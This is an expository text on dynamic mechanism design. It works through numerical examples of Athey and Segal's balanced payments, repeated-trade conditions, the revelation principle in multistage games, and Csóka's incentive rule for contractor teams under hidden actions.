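Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism keeps these incentives without outside money. Let $U_{-i}$ be the total payoff of everyone except agent $i$ over all periods, and let $r^{t-1}$ be all the reports made before period $t$. When agent $i$ makes a new report $r_{i,t}$, his incentive payment is the change it causes in the forecast of $U_{-i}$:

$$\gamma_{i,t}=E\big[U_{-i}\mid r^{t-1},r_{i,t}\big]-E\big[U_{-i}\mid r^{t-1}\big].$$

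Both forecasts treat all earlier reports as true and assume that everyone will be honest from now on. They leave out the other agents' reports for the current period. As in AGV, the others share the cost equally:

$$t_{i,t}=\gamma_{i,t}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\gamma_{j,t}.$$

The seller's report changes the buyer's expected value from 21 to $3.5s$, so the seller's incentive payment is $3.5(s-6)$. The buyer's report changes the seller's second-period cost from an expected $1.25s$ to $sb^2/2$, so the buyer's incentive payment is $0.75s$ if she reports 1 and $-0.75s$ if she reports 2.

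These payments alone would leave the seller with a loss, so suppose the buyer also pays him a fixed sum of 21. A fixed sum doesn't affect anyone's incentives.

| Seller's type | Buyer's type | Seller's incentive payment | Buyer's incentive payment | Net payment to seller, including the 21 | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | −7.5 |
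| 10 | 2 | 14 | −7.5 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −14 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −14 | −1.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If the seller's type is 10, claiming 2 instead of 1 costs the buyer 15, which is what the extra units cost the seller. The buyer therefore has the right incentives even though she knows the seller's type.

The seller also no longer gains by exaggerating. If his type is 4 and he claims 6, his incentive payment rises by 7, but his expected cost rises by 8.75. His lie also changes the buyer's incentive payment from plus or minus 3 to plus or minus 4.5, but the positive and negative amounts are equally likely, so the average is still zero.

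### Why a lie cannot change what an agent expects to pay the others

The general proof has two parts. Suppose agent $i$ lies in any way he likes while the others are honest.

We start with what agent $i$ has to contribute to the incentive payment $\gamma_{j,t}$ of an honest agent $j$. This payment is the change that $j$'s report makes to the planner's forecast of $U_{-j}$. Agent $i$'s lies may have made the forecast badly wrong, but the planner still has the right probabilities for what $j$ will report, because $j$ has been honest so far and $j$'s next type depends only on $j$'s own past and on public decisions. The forecast already weights $j$'s possible reports by these probabilities, so its expected change when the report arrives is zero. The expected value of $\gamma_{j,t}$ is therefore zero whatever $i$ has said, although his lies can make the payment larger or smaller in particular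 cases.

It remains to show that $i$'s own incentive payments reward him for the others' payoffs. Let $B_t$ be the forecast of $U_{-i}$ before the reports of period $t$, and $A_t$ the forecast after adding only $i$'s report, so that $\gamma_{i,t}=A_t-B_t$. Adding the others' honest reports turns $A_t$ into $B_{t+1}$. For the same reason as before, this change averages zero. Over $T$ periods, the expected sum of his incentive payments is therefore

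$$E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_{i,t}\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(B_{t+1}-B_t)\Big]=E[B_{T+1}]-B_1 .$$

The last forecast, $B_{T+1}$, is what the others received. The first, $B_1$, is made before any reports, so he can't affect it. Apart from this constant, he has the same expected utility as in the team mechanism, where he can't gain by lying.

Both parts need independent types. If $i$'s type helped to predict $j$'s, $i$ could misreport his type, know in which direction $j$'s report would move the planner's forecast, and profit from the error. The end of the proof also needs private values, because the planner calculates $B_{T+1}$ from reports, and it equals the others' true payoffs only if those payoffs don't depend on what $i$ really knew.

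Independence allows the buyer's second-period value to depend on her first-period value or on how much she consumed in the first period. It excludes a direct link between one agent's private information and another's.

The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When the numbers of types and decisions are finite and every type is always possible, Athey and Segal extend it to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy must be best at every point given his beliefs. Each agent believes that the others' latest reports are true, and no report can contradict this belief, because an honest agent could have made any of them. An agent learns nothing about the others by lying, so his beliefs about them stay the same. After lying, he continues in whatever way is best for him, which need not be honest.

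### Actions that nobody else sees

Athey and Segal's 2007 manuscript also allows hidden actions, which the 2013 published version leaves out. The planner makes the public decisions and also recommends an action to each agent. Each agent must be truthful (report what he learns) and obedient (follow the recommendation).

Suppose that after the first-period reports, the buyer can secretly spend 3 on equipment that raises the probability of $b=2$ from 1/2 to 3/4. The second-period payoff from trade is $2s$ if $b=2$ and $0.5s$ if $b=1$, so the equipment adds $0.375s$ on average. The planner should recommend it if the seller's type $s$ is above 8.

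If the seller's type is 10, the planner recommends the equipment and expects $b^2$ to average 3.25. The table shows the buyer's second-period payoffs, excluding any payment that her report can't affect.

| Buyer's type | Value of the goods | Incentive payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 40 | −3.75 | 36.25 |

The equipment raises the probability of the better outcome by 1/4, which is worth $15/4=3.75$ to her, so she buys it. If she disobeyed, her incentive payment would average 3.75 instead of zero, because the planner would be too optimistic about her. She would also save the equipment's cost of 3, but she would lose 7.5 in expected value from the goods, leaving her 0.75 worse off.

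She can't rescue the plan by lying afterwards, because her report still costs her exactly what it costs the seller. The general proof works for the same reason. The planner may have the wrong probabilities for an agent who has secretly disobeyed, but still has the right ones for everyone else. The result requires that the hidden action not directly affect the others' payoffs or information, so it doesn't cover a buyer who could secretly damage the seller's machinery.

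### Keeping both parties in the contract

The fixed payment of 21 makes both parties willing to sign. The seller gains $1.75s$ and the buyer breaks even on average. But they may not stay if either can walk away after the first period.

When nobody can leave, only the total payments affect incentives, so the contract can split them between the periods in any way. Suppose the buyer pays $2.25s$ in the first period and reimburses the seller's cost, $sb^2/2$, in the second. If both have been honest, neither gains by leaving before the second delivery. A seller of type 4 receives 9 and spends 2 in the first period, gaining 7, and breaks even in the second.

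The seller can do better by claiming 9. He then receives 20.25, spends 10.125 and leaves before the second delivery, gaining 10.125. This is why Athey and Segal (2007), in the supplement to *Designing Efficient Mechanisms for Dynamic Bilateral Trading Games*, require participation to be worthwhile even after an agent has lied. Postponing all the payments to the second period would stop the seller from leaving, but the buyer would then leave, because even if $b=2$ she would owe $4.25s$ for a delivery worth $4s$.

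A relationship without a final period can solve this problem, because an agent who leaves gives up all future trade. The agents pay one another directly, and if anyone withholds a payment or visibly departs from the agreed decision, they all stop cooperating for good. Athey and Segal prove that this sustains efficiency if the agents are patient enough and several conditions hold:

- The numbers of types and decisions are finite, and only the latest types and decisions affect what happens next.
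- Types are independent and values are private.
- If the others stop cooperating, an agent gets zero whatever he does.
- Under the efficient policy, the starting types have no lasting influence, and the average total payoff is positive.

Patience helps when today's news soon loses its influence. An incentive payment is a change in a forecast, so in that case it has an upper limit however much the agents care about the future. The value of future cooperation grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\delta)$, so if the agents are patient enough, it exceeds anything an agent could gain by refusing to pay.

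Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, work out how patient a buyer and a seller need to be to trade efficiently and voluntarily without a subsidy. They consider the total gains from trade that each side expects if its own starting type is the worst possible. Under mild smoothness conditions, such trade is possible exactly when these two expectations add up to at least the average gains from trade.

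Suppose both sides draw new types in every period from the same range. The worst type doesn't trade today but can expect the average gains from tomorrow on. Each side's expectation is therefore $\delta$ times the average, and the condition is $2\delta\ge1$, or $\delta\ge\frac12$. If each side instead keeps its type with probability $g$ and otherwise draws a new one, the same condition gives

$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{2-g}.$$

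The threshold is 0.67 for $g=0.5$ and 0.91 for $g=0.9$. If types never change, no amount of patience is enough. Trading more often therefore differs from being more patient, because it leaves types less time to change between trades. Skrzypacz and Toikka also show that efficient trade can be impossible even for arbitrarily patient agents if they have enough private information about their long-run prospects, such as a seller's average cost.

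Their condition guarantees either that the budget balances in every period or that both sides want to stay in every period. Guaranteeing both requires a stronger condition in general. It is impossible to have both if there is a fixed last period in which both sides have private information and might not gain from trade. That period is then a one-shot sale, and Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such a sale can't be efficient, voluntary and free of subsidies at once.

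### A shared and correct forecast

The balanced payments depend on the planner's probabilities, and the proof assumes that the agents share them. Suppose a seller of type 8 knows that $b$ will be 1, while the contract treats 1 and 2 as equally likely. He then knows that he will pay the buyer $0.75s$, calculated from the type he reports. If he reports honestly, he ends up with 14, including the fixed payment of 21. If he reports 11, he ends up with 15.125, and the total payoff from trade falls from 8 to 6.875.

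This is a serious weakness in practice, because the parties to a contract rarely agree on exact probabilities. The team mechanism is less affected because its payments depend on the payoffs that agents report, not on forecasts. But the planner still needs probabilities to find the efficient policy. Athey and Segal acknowledge that if agents hold different beliefs, every efficient rule must depend on such details. Hellwig (2021) found a similar limit for public goods whose value to everyone depends on a common shock. A version of AGV achieves efficiency and a balanced budget there, but no mechanism can do so if honesty must remain optimal whatever the probabilities are.

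Csóka argues that the assumption of independent types is also stronger than it looks in a dynamic setting. It implies that agents can learn about one another's past types only through public reports and decisions. An agent who has lied therefore can't show anyone evidence of the truth, even if he wants to. The planner must also know the right starting probabilities, and no agent may know more than the planner does about another agent's starting type.

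The sale itself still works when the payments must sum to zero, because each party pays the whole of the other's incentive payment. As the table of payments shows, the seller's utility doesn't depend on the buyer's type or on whether the buyer reports it truthfully. An honest buyer breaks even on average whatever the seller reports.

This protection disappears with three or more agents, because everyone then shares the cost of an incentive payment equally, including those the report doesn't affect. Csóka shows that two agents can use their reports to raise each other's incentive payments at the expense of the rest. They can do this without an agreement, because an agent who only suspects that the other has started has reason to join in. Honesty is still a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but only because each agent is certain that the others' latest reports are true. In Csóka's examples, even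 slight doubt can move every equilibrium away from honesty. For this reason, his own version makes the agents affected by a report settle the difference directly with the agent who made it.

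## A contractor whose work is only partly observed

The buyer in the two-period sale could secretly install equipment, but the contract stated what the equipment cost and how it changed the odds. A planner who hires a contractor usually knows neither. Csóka's *Efficient Teamwork* treats such a contractor as a black box. Others can exchange messages with him and see his results, but not his costs, his options, his luck or his choices.

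In Csóka's simplest example, a contractor chooses between two processes at time 1. The cheap process costs 3 and gives a good result with probability 0.6. The expensive process costs 4 and gives a good result with probability 0.7. He learns the result at time 5 with the cheap process and at time 7 with the expensive one. He can also do nothing, which costs nothing and always gives a bad result.

Suppose a good result is worth 20 to the planner and a bad one is worth nothing. The expensive process then has an expected total payoff of $0.7\times20-4=10$, and the cheap one $0.6\times20-3=9$, so the contractor should use the expensive process.

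After a bad result, the planner cannot tell whether the contractor lacked ability, chose the cheap process or had bad luck. A long record helps only a little. The planner would need about 240 jobs to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Even then, a rate of 0.6 could mean that the contractor always chose the cheap process or that he never had a better one.

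### The lies that partial observation permits

Before the work starts, the contractor can lie about his ability. He can claim that the expensive process succeeds with probability 0.9, overstate its cost, or deny that he has it.

The contractor can lie about chance events during the work. Suppose he discovers at time 3 whether the ground is firm or soft. Soft ground lowers the chance of a good result by 0.1 with either process, but it is so rare that it hardly affects the averages above. If only he sees the ground, he can claim that it is soft when it is firm.

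He can also lie about his actions by agreeing to use the expensive process and then using the cheap one. This saves him 1, and nobody can catch him because either process can produce either result.

A contractor can lie about timing by reporting news earlier or later than it arrives. If he has secretly used the cheap process, he knows the result at time 5, but announcing it then would reveal which process he used, so he waits until time 7. Until then, he knows the result while the planner believes nobody does.

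Finally, he can combine these lies into a plan in which each lie depends on what he has already said and learned. A contractor who has exaggerated his ability may later blame soft ground for a failure. He can also learn from the planner's instructions. If the planner suddenly asks him to hurry, he may infer that the rest of the project is going well and raise the price he names for hurrying.

The table shows which lies are possible at three levels of observation. In the first column, the planner sees everything, including the contractor's costs and odds. In the second, the planner sees which process the contractor uses but not his costs, his odds or the ground.

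| Lie | Everything public | Actions public, chance private | Only results public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating costs or odds, or denying an option | no | yes | yes |
| Claiming that firm ground is soft | no | yes | yes |
| Using the cheap process instead of the expensive one | no | no | yes |
| Holding back news | no | yes | yes |
| Combining lies | no | false reports only | false reports and hidden actions |

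The last row makes the problem much harder to analyse. Doepke and Townsend (2006), in *Dynamic mechanism design with hidden income and hidden actions*, consider a planner who insures an agent against income shocks that only the agent sees. The agent can also secretly save or invest. If he lies about his income, he can choose a different action for every payment and recommendation he might receive. With three actions and ten possible payments, there are 30 combinations of payment and recommended action, so each lie can go with any of $3^{30}$ action plans, or about 200 trillion.

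Doepke and Townsend set an upper limit on what a liar can gain after each payment and recommendation, so the planner doesn't have to check each plan, only that no single action exceeds its limit. This takes $10\times3^2=90$ conditions for each lie.

A mechanism can also fail entirely at its purpose when people can both lie and take hidden actions. Doepke and Townsend cite a result by Allen about people who can secretly borrow and lend on a perfect credit market. Whatever their true income, everyone then makes the reports that bring in the most money over time and uses the credit market to spread the money as they like. The planner can therefore offer no insurance beyond what people could get by borrowing and lending on their own.

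### Selling the project to the contractor

A fixed fee gives the contractor no reason to use the expensive process. The table compares a fee of 6 with a payment of 15 for a good result and a charge of 5 for a bad one.

| What the contractor does | Expected total payoff | His gain with a fee of 6 | His gain with 15 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | −5 |
| Cheap process | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Expensive process | 10 | 2 | 5 |

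With the fixed fee, the contractor gains most by doing nothing and blaming bad luck. If the planner can at least check that some work was done, the contractor uses the cheap process. A higher fee doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to every row.

The other payments come from selling the contractor the project, as Porter and colleagues did with a job that may fail. The next-best offer is worth 5 to the planner, so he pays the planner 5 and receives the value of the result. The planner ends up with 5 whether the result is good or bad. The contractor's gain is the expected total payoff minus 5 in every row, so he wants to choose the process that maximizes that total.

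The planner doesn't need to know the contractor's options. If the two payments differ by 20, the full value of a good result, the contractor makes the right choice whatever the costs and odds are. A difference of just over 10 would also make this contractor choose the expensive process, because the extra 0.1 chance of a good result would be worth more to him than the extra cost of 1. But if the better process cost 1.5 more than the cheap one, the difference would have to exceed 15. A difference of 30 would be too large, because a contractor would then spend up to 3 on an improvement worth only 2.

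The contractor does not gain by overstating his ability either. As under Porter and colleagues' rule, his report affects only whether he wins. Exaggerating could help him win only against an offer worth more than 10. If that offer were worth 12, he would win the contract but lose 2 on average.

The contractor can bid a single number instead of describing his work. That number is what the project would be worth if he carried it out in the best way. Csóka notes that this reduces the problem to an ordinary auction, however many hidden decisions and chance events the work involves. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is a dominant strategy, provided that everyone knows what each result is worth to the planner.

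If the winner instead pays his own bid, he still chooses the right process, because a fixed price doesn't change which process is better. But the wrong contractor may win. A contractor who could generate 10 might bid 8 to keep 2 for himself, and lose to one who could generate only 9 but bids 8.5.

### Risk and changing stakes

The contractor again bears all the risk. Including his costs, he gains 11 if the expensive process succeeds and loses 9 if it fails.

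If the contractor cannot pay the planner after a bad result, the planner may prefer an inefficient process even after learning all his costs and odds. To make him choose the expensive process, the planner would have to pay at least 10 for a good result, which leaves the planner with $0.7\times(20-10)=7$ on average. To make him choose the cheap process, the planner needs to pay only 5 for a good result, which leaves $0.6\times(20-5)=9$ on average. A planner who wants to keep as much money as possible therefore prefers the cheap process, although it lowers the expected total payoff from 10 to 9.

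Another difficulty is that the value of a good result may change during the work. Csóka's contractor can allow for this by leaving the value blank in his offer and letting the planner choose the process and name an amount $x$ before the contractor learns the result. If the planner chooses the expensive process, the contractor asks for $4+0.3x$ for a good result and $4-0.7x$ for a bad one. If he reported the odds honestly, these payments average 4, which covers his cost whatever $x$ is. With $x=20$ they are 10 and −10. Adding 5 to both for his advantage over the next-best offer gives 15 and −5, as before.

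Suppose a good result becomes worth 30 at time 6. The planner can raise $x$ by 10, so the contractor receives 3 more for a good result and 7 less for a bad one. This change leaves his expected payment the same if he has used the expensive process and lowers it by 1 if he has used the cheap one.

The planner has to set $x$ without letting the contractor refuse the change. A contractor who has secretly used the cheap process already knows the result at time 6, and if he could refuse, he would accept only when the result is good. His expected gain would then be $4+0.6\times3=5.8$, compared with 5 if he had used the expensive process. Using the cheap process would lose him 1 on its own, but it would be profitable if he also hid the result and chose when to accept.

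### Why one sale is not enough for a team

Now suppose the project has two parts and is worth 20 only if both succeed. The contractor does the second part. Another contractor does the first, and she learns its chance of success before he starts. That chance is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2.

If her news is good, he should use the expensive process, which adds 10 to the expected total payoff. If it is bad, he should do nothing, because the expensive process would yield $0.2\times0.7\times20=2.8$ at a cost of 4, and the cheap one would lose money too. Ignoring her costs, this plan is worth 5 on average. If he never hears her news, his best plan is to use the expensive process every time, which is worth $0.6\times0.7\times20-4=4.4$.

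If the planner sells the whole project to him, he has to hire her and faces the planner's original problem, because he can't see her news. If the planner instead pays each of them 20 when the project succeeds, the payments total 40 for a project worth 20. Fixed charges could recover the difference, but she would still have a reason to lie after bad news. Claiming that all is well would make him work, at a cost to him of 4, and bring her 2.8 on average.

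Charging her for his cost would remove this incentive, but the planner doesn't know his cost either. It depends on what he can do and which process he really uses. Each contractor's incentives therefore depend on what the other reports and does. Csóka's payment rule for teams deals with this by making each agent bear only the risks that arise from his own work.

The order of the questions also matters. If the planner first tells him to start and then asks what the job will cost, he can infer that her news is good and that his work is worth 14. He could then claim a cost of almost 14 instead of 4.

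### What agents should report and hear

A planner could use many systems of questions, offers and instructions, but needs to consider only direct mechanisms, in which agents report their private information and receive only recommended actions. By the revelation principle, any outcome the planner can achieve with some system of messages can also be achieved with a direct mechanism in which honesty and obedience form an equilibrium.

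Roger Myerson gave the principle its most general form for one-shot problems in 1982 and studied problems with several stages in 1986. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, describe a multistage mechanism in which, each period, an agent observes his news, reports it together with his previous action, receives a recommendation and then acts.

Their explanation of the principle, which goes back to Françoise Forges, uses an imaginary assistant. Suppose that, in some complicated system, the contractor does best by overstating his costs by a fifth and interpreting certain instructions loosely. He could instead tell the truth to a hired assistant, who would send the exaggerated reports and tell him what to do. He would have no reason to deceive an assistant who already follows his best strategy.

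If the planner's mechanism does the work of every agent's assistant, each agent is still willing to be honest and obedient. He can no longer change his assistant's strategy, so he has fewer ways to deviate.

A direct mechanism reveals nothing to an agent beyond his instruction, which can make obedience easier to achieve. Suppose a good result brings the contractor 12 or 9 more than a bad one, with equal probability, depending on another agent's news. If he hears only that he should use the expensive process, he expects a difference of 10.5 and obeys. If he also hears the news, he uses the cheap process whenever the difference is 9.

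Asking the agent to report information as it arrives also helps. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2008) observe in *Dynamic Mechanism Design* that an agent who has to report each piece of information before learning the next can lie in fewer ways than one who knows everything at the start.

The principle concerns what the planner can achieve in theory, and Csóka deliberately doesn't use it. In one of his examples, a contractor may finish early or late and lets the planner choose the difference $x$ between the payments for the two outcomes. The contractor dislikes risk, so he asks for a higher average payment when $x$ is larger. He asks for $\sqrt{399+(x/10)^2}$ dollars, which is 20 dollars if $x$ is 10 and about 22.3 dollars if $x$ is 100. A direct mechanism in which he reports only costs and probabilities wouldn't let him make this offer. The planner could add a question about risk, but would have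 to foresee that it mattered.

### When the revelation principle fails

Forges proved the principle for Nash equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it can fail for sequential equilibrium, which, unlike Nash equilibrium, requires agents to behave sensibly even after events that should never happen. An agent who sees such an event must form beliefs that small mistakes by the others could explain, and must then act in his own interest.

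In their example, a worker chooses A, B or C. C is always bad for her. She then privately sees a signal, which is equally likely to be $n$ or $p$. The planner chooses A or B, and an inspector sees whether the planner's choice differs from the worker's. The worker would gain if the choices differed, so the planner wants the inspector to threaten to punish her. But the inspector is willing to punish her only if he is sure that she chose C and saw $p$.

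A direct mechanism can't make the inspector sure of C and $p$. It requires an honest worker to obey any recommendation. She would never obey one to choose C, so the planner can't recommend C, even by mistake. If she chose C by mistake, she would report whichever signal made punishment less likely, so the inspector could never think C and $p$ more than 50% likely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by adding a message, the "free pass", in which the planner promises to ignore the worker's reports. A worker who receives it has nothing to lose by telling the truth. The inspector can then explain an unexpected difference by supposing that the planner mistakenly sent a free pass, that the worker mistakenly chose C and honestly reported $p$, and that the planner mistakenly acted on her report. In equilibrium, the planner never sends the free pass.

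The principle does hold for sequential equilibrium if there is only one agent, if agents have no hidden actions, or if they have no private information. It therefore covers the single contractor but not every team. It also holds in general for a more permissive version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The failure has little effect on calculations. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a planner can find every sequential equilibrium outcome by studying direct mechanisms alone. The planner looks for Nash equilibria in which nobody ever takes an action that no reasonable belief could justify. Implementing some of these outcomes may still require the extra message.

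### After a lie or a disobeyed instruction

Sugaya and Wolitzky require honesty and obedience only from agents who have never lied to the planner. A contractor who has used the wrong process but has not yet lied about it should therefore admit it in his next report. Once he has lied, he may do whatever suits him best from then on. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, impose a similar condition.

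Robert Townsend proposed a stricter version in 1988, in which agents report their entire history in every period. An agent who lied earlier can then correct the lie, and honesty has to be optimal for him even after he has lied. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this version doesn't enlarge the set of achievable outcomes, but it lets the planner check departures from honesty and obedience one at a time.

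Suppose a rescue crew can turn a failing attempt into a good result. The planner has to book the crew at time 4, before anyone knows the result, at a cost of 7.5. If the chance of a good result is 0.7, the crew adds $0.3\times20=6$ to the expected value and isn't worth booking. If the chance is 0.6, the crew adds 8 and is worth booking. The chance can be 0.6 either because the ground is soft or because the contractor has secretly used the cheap process.

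Suppose the planner asks only about the ground, which is the contractor's current type, and the ground is in fact firm. The table shows the contractor's expected gain in two cases: when the planner charges him the full cost of the crew, and when the planner subsidises the crew and charges him 6.5.

| Process used | Ground reported | Crew booked | Gain, crew at 7.5 | Gain, crew at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
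| Expensive | firm | no | 5 | 5 |
| Expensive | soft | yes | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Cheap | firm | no | 4 | 4 |
| Cheap | soft | yes | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the subsidy, the contractor can't raise his gain by lying about the ground while using the expensive process, or by using the cheap process while being honest about the ground. But if he lies and uses the cheap process, his gain rises from 5 to 5.5. A planner who tested honesty and obedience separately would miss this joint deviation, which lowers the expected total payoff from 10 to 9.5 and the planner's share from 5 to 4.

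At the full price, he has no reason to use the cheap process. But if he has used it anyway, he gains 0.5 by falsely reporting soft ground. Honesty about his current type is no longer optimal, because the planner still assumes the expensive process when forecasting, and an honest report about the ground can't correct that.

If the contractor reports his full history, he can say that the ground is firm but that he used the cheap process, and the planner will book the crew. At the full price, he then gains 4.5 without lying. The flaw in the subsidised price also becomes easier to find, because he can gain 5.5 just by disobeying once and then reporting honestly. But the planner must not punish him for admitting that he used the cheap process, or he will claim instead that the ground is not firm.

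Tian builds a general theory on reports of this kind. In each period, an agent reports all his types and signals so far and all his own past actions. Tian proves that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold, given consistent beliefs:

- After any report, true or false, the recommended action is best for the agent, provided that he reports honestly and obeys from the next period on.
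- Reporting honestly and obeying is at least as good as any plan of false reports combined with the best actions for that plan.

The second condition rules out joint deviations. It fails with the subsidised crew because the planner has to compare honesty with the cheap process, which is the best one for a contractor who will claim soft ground.

Sometimes an agent needs to report only his current type. In Doepke and Townsend's model, a hidden investment affects only the next period's income. Once the agent knows that income, he can judge his prospects from it alone, so he doesn't need to report the investment. The planner still can't know how likely each income was, so it promises a separate level of future utility for each possible income. The contractor differs because he has to report before his hidden choice has produced a visible result.

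Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), whose theory is Tian's main point of comparison, let the planner ask only for current types. Tian shows that their conditions no longer guarantee the revelation principle when actions are hidden. Two mechanisms can recommend the same action and still lead agents to take different ones, which changes what they learn later. Asking only for current types may still work, but Tian leaves that to be checked in each case.

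Tian's revelation principle also assumes that an agent faces the same probabilities of future events in the direct mechanism as in the one it replaces. This assumption is demanding because it must hold after every history, including those that follow a lie or a disobeyed instruction. Tian gives sufficient conditions, but these must also hold after every possible departure from honesty or obedience. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and the mechanism may have others with different outcomes.

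## Hiring and directing a team for a risky project

Selling a project to one contractor gives him the right incentives, but a team needs a rule under which each member bears only the risks of his own work. Csóka developed one in *Efficient Teamwork*, which first appeared in 2006. The planner initially knows nothing about the candidates, not even how likely different abilities are, and has to choose a team before directing it.

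Each candidate reports his work as a decision tree, a branching diagram of everything that can happen. Some branches are choices, such as which process to use, and others are chance events, with their probabilities. Each path ends with its total cost and the results that everyone can verify. If the work depends on other people's results, such as the date a part arrives, the tree has branches for those too. The planner combines the trees, chooses the team and rejects the other candidates, who get a utility of zero.

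### Comparing whole teams

Suppose a machine consists of a casing and a motor. It is worth 20 to the planner if both parts work and nothing otherwise. The main example in *Efficient Teamwork* has the same structure, with two candidates for each of two tasks.

| Candidate | Part | Total cost | Chance of success | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | casing | 6 | 1 | spends everything at the start |
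| Agent 2 | casing | 7 | 1 | spends 1 at the start and can stop before spending the other 6 |
| Agent 3 | motor | 9 | 0.8 | learns the result only at the end |
| Agent 4 | motor | 4 | 0.5 | learns the result before agent 2 has to spend the 6 |

Agent 4's tree also contains a careless method, which costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.3.

The planner works backwards from the end of the combined tree, choosing the best decision in each state. If agents 2 and 4 form the team and she works carefully, the last decision is whether he should finish the casing. The table shows the total payoff, including costs already incurred.

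| Agent 4's news | Agent 2 finishes | Agent 2 stops |
|---|---|---|
| The motor works | 20 − 4 − 7 = 9 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| The motor fails | −4 − 7 = −11 | −4 − 1 = −5 |

He should finish only if the motor works. The two kinds of news are equally likely, so the project is worth $(9-5)/2=2$ at the start. With the careless method it would be worth 1.2. The same calculation for every possible team gives these values:

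| | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 |

Agents 2 and 4 win, although neither would win a separate contest for their own part. Agent 1 makes the casing more cheaply than agent 2. With a free casing, agent 3's motor would be worth $0.8\times20-9=7$ and agent 4's would be worth 6. The winning team is better because agent 4's news comes early enough for agent 2 to act on it. An auction based only on each candidate's price and success rate would not take this timing into account.

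### Paying for changes in the project's value

Once the team starts work, the planner tells each agent what to do and updates the plan as news arrives. The payment to an agent has three parts:

1. The planner reimburses the cost his tree gives for the path that his work has taken.
2. Whenever he reports a chance event, the planner recalculates the expected total payoff and pays him the increase or charges him the decrease.
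3. The planner adds second-price compensation, which is the amount by which the project would have been worth less at the start without him.

Let $\hat c_i$ be agent $i$'s reported cost and $E_i$ the set of chance events he reports. Let $V$ be the expected total payoff in a given state of the project, $V_0$ its value at the start, and $V_0^{-i}$ the starting value without agent $i$. Then

$$t_i=\hat c_i+\sum_{e\in E_i}\big[V(\text{after }e)-V(\text{before }e)\big]+V_0-V_0^{-i}.$$

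In the example, the best team without agent 2 or without agent 4 consists of agents 1 and 3 and is worth 1. Each winner therefore gets compensation of $2-1=1$.

Agent 2 has no chance events of his own. He receives $7+1=8$ if he finishes and $1+1=2$ if the planner stops him, so he gains 1 in either case. Agent 4's news changes the project's value from 2 to either 9 or −5. She receives $4+7+1=12$ if the motor works and $4-7+1=-2$ if it fails, so she pays 2 if it fails. Her payments average 5 and her work costs 4, so she also gains 1 on average.

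The difference between her two payments is 14, the prize minus the 6 that agent 2 still has to spend. She therefore takes his costs into account when she reports her news. He can't exploit the good news by asking for more, because he stated his price before anyone had heard the news.

The planner ends up with zero whether or not the motor works, because the compensation uses up the project's value of 2. If the motor works, the payments add up to 20, which is the whole prize. If it fails, the 2 from agent 4 goes to agent 2.

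### Lies about luck, effort and ability

The table tests some of agent 4's possible lies.

| What agent 4 does | Average payment | Her cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully and reports honestly | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Uses the careless method and reports honestly | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Works carefully but always reports failure | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Works carefully but always reports success | 2 | 4 | −2 |

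If she secretly uses the careless method, her gain falls by 0.8, exactly as much as the project's value does. If she conceals a success, her gain falls by 14, because the planner stops a project that would have succeeded.

If she falsely reports success, agent 2 finishes the casing and everyone then sees that the motor doesn't work. The contract has to specify what happens if a result contradicts a report. Here the project's value drops by 20 at that point and she pays that amount, so she ends up paying 8 instead of 2. The extra 6 is what agent 2 wasted on the casing.

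Agent 4 could also lie about her ability before the work starts. If she claims that her careful method succeeds with probability 0.9, the team appears to be worth 7.6 instead of 2. Her compensation rises by 5.6, but the payment for success falls by 5.6 and the charge for failure rises by 5.6, so she still receives 12 if she succeeds and pays 2 if she fails. As with the single contractor, exaggerating can only change whether she wins and what the planner asks her to do. If her true chance were 0.4, the team would be worth only 0.6, and agents 1 and 3 should win. By claiming 0.5, she would take the job from them and lose 0.4 on average.

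### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof, like Athey and Segal's balanced payments, relies on the fact that an honest agent's payments for luck average zero even if other agents have lied. This holds because the lies change neither his odds nor the planner's knowledge of them, though they may affect how much money depends on his luck.

Before compensation, the planner also always ends up with the value $V_0$ calculated from the reports. Efficient decisions don't change the expected total payoff, so only chance events can change it, and the planner passes each such change on to the agent who reports it.

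Now suppose that agent $i$ lies in any way he likes while everyone else is honest. The planner gets $V_0$ minus all the compensation, and the other agents expect to gain their own compensation. Together they expect

$$V_0-(V_0-V_0^{-i})=V_0^{-i},$$

which agent $i$ can't influence. The expected total for everyone can't exceed the highest value the project can really have. Agent $i$ therefore can't expect more than that value minus $V_0^{-i}$, and honesty already gives him this amount. The argument covers false trees, false news, hidden actions and all their combinations at once.

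Csóka called the result a quasi-dominant equilibrium. Once the candidates have submitted their trees, an honest agent can expect at least a fixed utility whatever the others do. If all the trees are honest, these guarantees add up to the highest attainable total, so no agent can expect more than his own guarantee. The result holds for any combination of true trees and doesn't depend on what the agents believe about one another. A finite game also has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium with the same opening reports and expected utilities.

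Honesty is not a dominant strategy. Suppose agent 2 could secretly prepare for a large motor, a small one or both. Each preparation costs 1 and saves him 3 if a motor of that size arrives, so he should prepare for a size if its probability is above one third. If the probabilities depend on how agent 4 works, and he can't see her work, no plan is best for him whatever she does.

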